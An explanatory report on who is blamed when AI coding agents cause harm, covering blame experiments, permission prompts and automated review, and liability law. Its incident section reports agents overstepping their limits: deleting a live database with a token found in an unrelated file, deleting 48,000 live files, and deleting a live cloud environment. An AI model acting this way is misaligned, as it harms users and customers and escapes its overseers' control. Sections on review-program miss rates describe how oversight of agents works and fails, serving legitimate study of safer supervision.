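A machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian received a blame rating of 76, so sharing control with a careless human lowered its rating by 16 to 27 points. Sharing control with another machine lowered it less. In the first study, a machine driver received 68 when the monitor was a machine and 57 when the monitor was human. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so they weren't blaming the machine less because they thought it was a worse driver.

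These ratings average blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's rating also combines the car with its manufacturer, so they can't show whether the human's presence reduced blame for the manufacturer more than for the car. The difference also disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

A real crash illustrates the pattern. In May 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into a white lorry trailer that neither the system nor the driver had noticed, and the driver died. Awad and colleagues report that press attention turned to the driver and to a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumour.

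In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people blame a human more if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. *The Illusion of Control*, a summary from the American Council on Science and Health, describes one of the team's surveys, in which 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injured a child. If the car had a manual mode, respondents saw the human as more of a cause and found it easier to imagine that the human could have prevented the injury. Both judgements were associated with more blame.

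The user of a coding agent can nearly always stop it or type the commands herself, which gives her something like a manual mode. If the finding carries over to coding agents, observers will blame her for not stepping in, even when the agent worked too fast for anyone to follow.

Observers can also shift some blame to a machine that has no control. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people stories about a driver whose AI assistant could only warn her, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated their agreement that each was responsible, from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the AI 47 points higher when it had been on than when it had been off, and the driver 28 points lower. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the AI.

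The assistant got more credit than blame. When the driver avoided the crash, switching the AI on raised its responsibility rating by 137 points, and participants considered it about as responsible as the driver. Yet they mostly described it as a tool, whether or not the driver crashed. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, so a human-sounding voice does not explain why they held it responsible.

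To test whether intelligence mattered, the researchers gave 194 other people the crash stories with a warning system that did not use AI. These participants did not hold the system more responsible when it was on than when it was off. The effect on the driver is less clear, because they rated her responsibility 17 points lower when the system was on. Longin and colleagues treat this drop as chance, but it is more than half the size of the drop with AI. Calling a device "AI" evidently makes people hold it more responsible, but it is less certain that AI excuses the user more than another device would.

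The bank-team stories by Nyilasy and colleagues don't say who made the decision. Observers gave the human a larger share of responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, and the gap was almost as large for a filing error (65 points against 54) as for a serious wrong such as falsifying a loan application (66 against 51). People seem to assume that the decision was mostly the human's.

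### Predicting who gets blamed for the deletion

If findings about bank robberies and car crashes also apply to coding agents, blame for the deleted table should depend on who chose to delete it, who could have stopped the deletion and who else took part. Observers would put most of the blame on the engineer if she had told the agent to delete that table. They would probably blame the agent more if she had asked only for a tidier database and the agent had deleted the table without checking with her.

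In fact the agent asked and she approved, so the evidence is mixed, because the agent chose the deletion but she had the last chance to prevent it. The closest comparison is the car that a machine drove while a human monitored, where observers blamed the human somewhat more. A single click could therefore be enough for observers to blame her most. Nobody has tested this with a coding agent, and we can only guess how much the blame would shift.

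Blame may also depend on whether observers think the engineer was obliged and able to stop the agent. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) reports experiments using a mushroom-picking game, in which blame depended on how far people thought each party was obliged and able to prevent the harm. A prompt that doesn't say whether the database is live leaves the engineer with a duty to check but little ability to do so. The manual-mode results suggest that observers may make little allowance for this limited ability.

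In the same mushroom research, people blamed the AI less when it explained its decisions. A prompt that gave the agent's reason for deleting the table would help the engineer catch the mistake, but could also leave her with less of an excuse if she missed it.

The other parties affect the user's blame most if she asked for nothing harmful. She may look less guilty in an incident report that mentions the language model, the tool that ran the command and a developer who skipped safety tests than in one that mentions only her and "the agent", even though she did the same thing.

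## Approval prompts and what a coding agent may do by default

The engineer's click was supposed to prevent the table's deletion, whoever gets the blame for it. A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes a particular action. Unless the user changes it, an approval default determines which actions an agent takes without asking. Coding tools used to rely heavily on prompts. In 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so that a second program, rather than the user, now approves or blocks most actions.

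### Six ways to control an agent

In the simplest arrangement, the agent stops before each command or file edit, and the user allows or refuses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts show one line of raw command, which tells the user less than a plan or a preview of the changes would.

She can also set standing rules that allow some kinds of action, forbid others and require a prompt for the rest. Rules save her from answering the same question again, but she has to foresee what the agent will try. She can instead approve a plan before work starts, which covers many actions with one decision, but the plan may not mention a command that causes damage.

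A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code run commands freely inside one cut approval prompts by 84%. Files inside the sandbox remain exposed, and some legitimate work fails until someone grants more access.

With automated review, a second program, rather than a person, allows or blocks an agent's action. Finally, the user can ask for no checks, which lets the agent do anything her own account can do.

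Most tools combine several of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the defaults of six tools. The middle columns cover the tools' built-in editing functions, and the last covers commands the agent runs in the shell, the text interface to the operating system.

| Tool | Editing files in the project | Editing files elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
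|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Refuse | On, but the user can rerun a failed command outside it |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, but the user can rerun a failed command outside it |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask | Refuse | Optional |

The six companies evidently disagree about what an agent may do without asking, even something as basic as editing a file. The row for Claude Code describes its older, manual default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with automated review from 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start that way on every plan. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode, so opening someone else's code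 doesn't loosen a user's defaults.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. The rejected plans show that users do object when they have something substantial to read. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't a clean comparison of how carefully people check for danger.

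People become less inclined to approve each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users.

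Anthropic reads this as a shift in supervision from approving steps to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt more often are paying attention to the work, but not necessarily looking out for harm.

Many users had turned off prompts before the default changed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. 62% had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. For these people, automated review replaces no review, which is much easier to improve on than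 careful human review.

Independent surveys find similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading and approving every request "really is exhausting."

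Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review may not catch a harmful action, because a command that deletes a table may leave no trace in the code.

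Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more commands, and the association remained. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful with several sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands. These findings rely on self-reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

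### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To measure how often people miss dangerous prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands actually ran. Anthropic then checked how its automated review handled the same commands.

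Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the program blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
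| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The program alone caught 937 commands. Adding a human check of this kind would have raised that to 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Both the program and the testers missed the other 110, about one in ten of the total.

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the program blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116), a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the program misses also seem hard for people to recognize, at least from the text of a prompt, so a person who sees the same text is a poor backup for the program.

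It is unclear how far this result carries over to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product, had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and published the result while announcing the new default. The testers were not protecting their own systems and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. An engineer with live customer records at stake would presumably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were supposed to be obvious.

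These doubts could greatly change the size of the gap without reversing it. If people caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own systems, they would still catch only 54%. But the experiment can't show that human approval adds exactly 0.6 points in real work, because that figure depends on who the people are and how many prompts they have already answered.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The sessions involved real projects, an advantage over the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their systems were riskier.

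Simon Willison, a programmer with no stake in the product, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automated review is better than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's separate claim that its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

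### Inattention is not a looser standard

A tester who approves a dangerous command may think an agent should be allowed to run it, or she may not have noticed what the command does. Only the first explanation would mean that she holds the agent to a looser standard than herself.

Let $r$ be the chance that she reads a dangerous prompt and understands it, and $a$ the chance that she accepts the danger once she has understood it. She refuses the command with probability

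$$r(1-a).$$

In the experiment, this product was 0.136, which fits two explanations equally well. Testers may have refused every danger they understood, in which case $a$ is 0 and they understood only 13.6% of the prompts. Or they may have understood every prompt, in which case $a$ is 0.864 and they knowingly accepted most of the dangers.

The decline within sessions is easier to explain by people ceasing to read the prompts than by a change in their standards. If standards alone explained it, people who refused 17% of clearly dangerous commands at the start would have had to decide within one sitting that all but 5% were fine. Some of this inattention may be sensible, since 50 harmless prompts in a row are a reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

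People also say they set strict limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access, 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

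Researchers could measure $a$ directly by stopping people just after they approve a dangerous command, showing them what it would have done, and asking whether they still approve. If 95% now refuse, $a$ is 0.05 and $r$ must have been about 0.14. To answer the title question, researchers would also need a baseline for how careful people are when they act themselves. For instance, they could give the same developers a list of commands to run, with one dangerous command among them. If the developers run that command as often as they approve it for an agent, delegation hasn't changed how careful they are. The 1,053-tester experiment has no such comparison group.

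Code review offers the closest thing to a comparison with how people treat human work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project that someone else can accept, comment on or send back. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review among their earliest reviews to 0.79 among their latest.

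While reviewers grew more lenient with agents, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. By then, reviewers approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than humans' changes. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments.

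Better code could also explain that pattern, since reviewers would approve more of it and find less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. If the later, quickly approved changes contained more faults than human changes that passed the same review, that would be evidence of either inattention or a looser standard. If they contained no more faults, the reviewers were probably right to trust them.

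### Rules that people write for themselves

Standing rules seem to avoid the problem of fatigue because people can write them before they get tired, but they only help if people actually make those decisions. In the bargaining experiments, people who decided in advance held out for fairer treatment.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and purchases. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let 8 routine actions through and passed the other 10 to the person. The third group first wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending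 or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve every action and 54% in the group with the model. The difference from the approval group was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model group was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

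Rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. The table shows how often people approved some of these actions when prompted.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
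| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

The last column exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But this group stopped fewer actions overall even counting those automatic refusals. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel safe. Yan also added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

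In the group asked to approve every action, approval ranged from 88% for the phone call to 21% for the public post. Approval wouldn't vary this much if people were clicking without reading. With 18 prompts in plain language, participants evidently read them and decided, and some approved because they wanted the lounge pass. A high approval rate here partly reflects consent, whereas the testers who approved dangerous shell commands probably didn't notice what they were approving. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the contrast comes from the wording of the prompts and how much from their number.

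### How automated review makes mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the reviewing program handles the agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps a history of changes. A language model reviews almost everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

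The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it wants to block, it looks again and reasons through the case. The second look prevents most of the needless blocks, but the program then misses more than twice as many overreaching actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

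The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since revised the program.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the program had correctly classified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite shared history. This helps explain why the program did better on the testers' commands, which were clearly dangerous, than on actions like these.

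*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test built around deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17%.

Commands are also hard to approve when their effects are unclear. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another, so nobody can judge it reliably from its text. They built a reviewer that runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, checks what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with their reviewer and in 15 to 21% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's. Like Anthropic, they were testing their own system, but their point about judging commands from text is convincing, and it applies equally to a human who sees only the command.

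### Choosing the defaults

A prompt is worth showing if it prevents more harm than the interruption costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the user would object to an action if she understood it, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, $d$ the chance that she catches the problem when asked, and $c$ the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose one routine command in 1,000 would lose her an eight-hour working day, and each prompt takes her ten seconds to answer. A prompt would save her about four seconds on average if she caught 13.6% of the bad commands, as the testers did, and about 17 seconds if she caught 60%, as Yan's participants did. Only in the second case does it save more time than it takes. A prompt's value therefore depends on her attention, which depends on how many other prompts she gets. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this point by treating attention as a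 limited budget, so that each routine approval uses up some of the attention she will need for a dangerous one.

Whether a coding agent should ask for approval depends mostly on how easily the action can be undone, how much it affects, and how clearly the user authorized it. The first two determine how much could be lost, and the third affects how likely the user is to object.

#### Can anyone undo it?

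Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Among cases where they could tell whether the victim recovered the data, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these percentages are a poor guide to typical accidents, but they do show that the damage often can't be undone.

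Making an action reversible can be better than asking for approval. If an agent copies a table before deleting it, the data can be recovered even if nobody read the prompt. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less from the user.

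Some actions still can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a password. These may be rare enough for an agent to ask before each one. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about those would interrupt once in 125 actions. But a model made the estimate from limited context, and the share is probably higher for work on live systems.

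#### Whom can it affect?

A user is entitled to risk harm that stays within her own project. Of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% extended beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets. Customers and colleagues haven't agreed to the risks the user takes, and they can't stop the agent.

People seem to want more control over an agent when its action reaches someone else and can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. Their desire for it to ask first was strongest when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale), and weaker when it checked an important assignment before submission. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success. The students clearly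 cared about more than how much was at stake, but one small group and one email can't show whether they were concerned about reaching another person or about being unable to undo the action.

#### Did the user actually ask for it?

An instruction that gives only a goal, which already makes it easier for people to cheat through a machine, also leaves unclear what the agent may do. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches on a shared server, though the user might have meant only those on her own machine. The reviewing program now treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, "clear out the old tables" doesn't authorize the agent to delete any particular table.

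This matches what developers say they want. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

The next table suggests defaults for common actions that the user hasn't specifically asked for, based on their reversibility and reach. Nobody has tested these defaults as a set.

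| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who could suffer? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit project files under version control | Yes | The user | Go ahead, and show the changes afterwards |
| Run tests | Usually | The user | Go ahead in a sandbox |
| Delete work that has no other copy | No | The user | Make a copy first, or ask |
| Change a shared or live system | Sometimes | Colleagues and customers | Ask, and show the expected effects |
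| Send an email or publish something | No | People outside the project | Show a preview and ask |
| Send passwords or private data elsewhere | No | Anyone the data concerns | Refuse |

A clear instruction can relax some of these. If a user has written an email and told the agent to send it to a named person, asking her again only trains her to approve prompts without reading them. But authorization doesn't correct a mistaken belief. The engineer approved the deletion of that table thinking it was on the test system. The agent could have checked and shown her a prompt that read "live database, 40,000 customer records, no backup since Monday", which would have let her make an informed decision.

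Her own routine is a good source for such defaults. An agent can check which system it is on and look for a backup every time without using her attention. This holds the agent to the standard she meets on her best days.

### Why people should still approve some actions

Anthropic argues against laws that would make people approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. That is a fair reading of the evidence on routine prompts, where people catch few problems. But the evidence doesn't show that approval is useless when prompts are few and informative, so it doesn't justify a company dropping human approval altogether.

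The program is weakest at judging what the user meant to allow, which she knows best. It often recognizes that an action is dangerous but gets her intent wrong. Anthropic concedes that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The program can also make human approval more useful by reducing the number of prompts. Suppose 2 of 1,000 actions go too far. A person asked to approve every action has to find those 2 among 1,000 prompts. At the March error rates, the program would stop about 4 harmless actions and, on average, 1.7 of the bad ones. If it sent her only the actions it stopped, she would get about six prompts, and nearly three in ten would concern a real problem. In Claude Code, however, the agent usually looks for a safer route after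 a block, and manual approval begins after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

She would still never see the bad actions that the program let through. It is therefore safer to require her approval for the worst kinds of action, such as deleting live data, even if the program would allow them. This takes little of her attention if such actions are rare.

Approval prompts can also let people change an action, rather than only accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that large platforms are moving towards richer forms of oversight. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return a proposed action to a person, who can change its details or add missing context before it runs. An engineer who has to type the name of the database is more likely to notice if it is the wrong one.

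Organizations can also check whether their approvers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring for low-quality approvals, auditing past decisions, rotating people between tasks and assigning approvals to people with the expertise to judge the output. It also proposes regular practice without AI, since someone who no longer deletes tables herself may forget what to check. These proposals are untested, and each takes time that the agent was supposed to save. But if a company skips them and keeps the prompts, its approvals may prevent few mistakes, while the person who clicked still takes much of the blame.

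## Who answers when a coding or operations agent causes harm

Assigning blame is easy, but when an agent deletes data, someone also has to restore it, compensate the customers and perhaps lose a job. Companies already disagree about who that should be. Coding agents have destroyed live data or disrupted services several times since 2025, and most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from people and companies with something to lose.

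### Three incidents

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his own account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

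The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete live data. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. As a result, when renters came to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them.

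Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised guardrails had not stopped the command. He blamed Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited permissions, for deleting without confirmation and for storing backups beside the original. He put off the question of whether the model was responsible. His own company had decided to leave one of these tokens in a file, and he wrote only that they would never have stored it if they had known what it could do.

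He also published what he called the agent's confession, its reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The rule quoted in the reply banned destructive commands in Git, a version control program, and didn't mention databases. A model writes such an explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system had treated it like any other script. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed, though he admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane feared that the recent data was gone for good, but Railway recovered all of it. The company also changed its system so that deletions by program can be undone for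 48 hours, as deletions through its website already could. Tom's Hardware read this as an admission of some culpability.

Other developers were more critical of the user. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said people would be fine if they didn't keep a key "in a random file like this guy did". The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, criticised both the token's power and the decision to store it.

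The evidence for a second deletion is weaker because it rests on a Reddit post that its author has since removed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked for repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. One task was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery. The developer had authorised the repairs but not the deletion of live files. Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for keeping no remote backup.

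In the third case, Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and ran the service. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and had told the newspaper, according to Gizmodo, that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

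Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. That comparison with people's own acts is true, but it leaves out how likely the accident is in each case. Suppose an engineer with that access deletes a live environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent does so once in 100. The access allows either of them to cause the accident, but it is a hundred times as likely with the agent.

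Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review, also suggests that the error was not only one engineer's. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon again blamed user error but conceded that the error had done more damage than its own systems should have allowed.

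In each dispute, the people and companies involved mostly blamed somebody else. We would expect this from the experiments on self-serving blame, although several of the accusations can be true at once.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004, long before coding agents existed, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict what it will do. An operator who follows the machine's manual is responsible for the result, but if the brakes fail in a way the manual doesn't mention, we hold the manufacturer responsible instead. A machine that learns may do things that neither of them could have predicted, and then it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

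The argument is stronger for particular acts than for kinds of act. Nobody at Anthropic or Cursor could have predicted that an agent would delete that volume on that Friday, but a vendor that measures how often its agents overstep knows that some of them will. A bus company can't predict which driver will crash next year, but we still expect it to train its drivers and buy insurance. The gap is therefore real for guilt, which requires wrongdoing, but much narrower for the duties to prevent harm and pay for it.

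In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and described a different danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human who had little control can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

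Matthias's account of who deserves blame and Elish's account of who gets it can both be right about the same accident. When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident.

The engineer who approved the table's deletion was closely involved, but whether she is a crumple zone depends on how much control her approval gave her. Suppose the prompt showed only a command and a table name, and both the test and live systems had a table of that name. She could decide whether the command ran, but she couldn't tell from the screen whether it was safe. Blaming her for the result would be unfair. Others could still be responsible, because someone designed a prompt that leaves out the database, and someone gave a testing session access to live data.

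If the prompt had named the live database and she had clicked within a second, she would have had control and failed to use it. Blame is harder to assign in the case between these two, where the prompt is clear but is her sixtieth of the afternoon. By that point, professional testers were missing nearly every dangerous command, so part of the failure belongs to whoever chose to send her so many prompts.

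Amazon's phrase "user error" could also describe a crumple zone, but the public facts aren't enough to tell. The phrase is fair if the engineer set up the faulty access role herself, knowing what it allowed, but not if she inherited the role from another team.

### The law at the end of 2026

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out the simplest version of the gap argument in civil cases. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover the engineer, her employer and the vendor. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

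The act alone doesn't make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove, for instance, that a company failed to take ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether others were at fault. A letter of support published by the University of San Diego (2025) described the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be, so it may change few verdicts.

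A vendor in California can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, which is close to Matthias's argument. It can also argue that the user was careless. The act narrows the responsibility gap by stopping defendants from blaming the machine, but they can still blame the nearest person, so the crumple zone is unchanged.

Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. A page it linked to ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held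 that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision supports the idea that a company answers to outsiders for the machines it gives them to use. But it's a small-claims ruling about something a chatbot wrote, and it doesn't address agents that act or what the company might recover from whoever supplied the software.

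The European law goes furthest of the three, but only for some victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI supplied over the internet, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so none of the three incidents would qualify.

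They also wouldn't help a company that had lost its business data, because only natural persons can claim, and lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes. The table shows how these limits apply to losses that a defective agent might cause.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's customer records | No | The victim is a company, and the data is professional |
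| A freelancer's client files | No | The data is professional |
| Files used for both work and family | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A private person's photos, with no other copy | Yes | Private data that she can't get back |
| The same photos, with a free backup | Probably not | She has lost nothing of value |
| A renter's cost of finding another car | No | Purely financial losses don't count by themselves |

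The new protection does not cover most of what coding agents work on, but a company can still sue under its contract with the vendor or under national negligence law.

Where the directive applies, it addresses the concerns raised by both Matthias and Elish. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, and the directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A court could extend that reasoning to someone who approves many prompts and then mistakenly approves a harmful one, though no court has yet had the chance to do so. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was negligent. A vendor can't exclude its liability through its terms of service. If the defect is in a component, such as a model inside a coding tool, the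 makers of both the component and the product can be liable for the whole loss.

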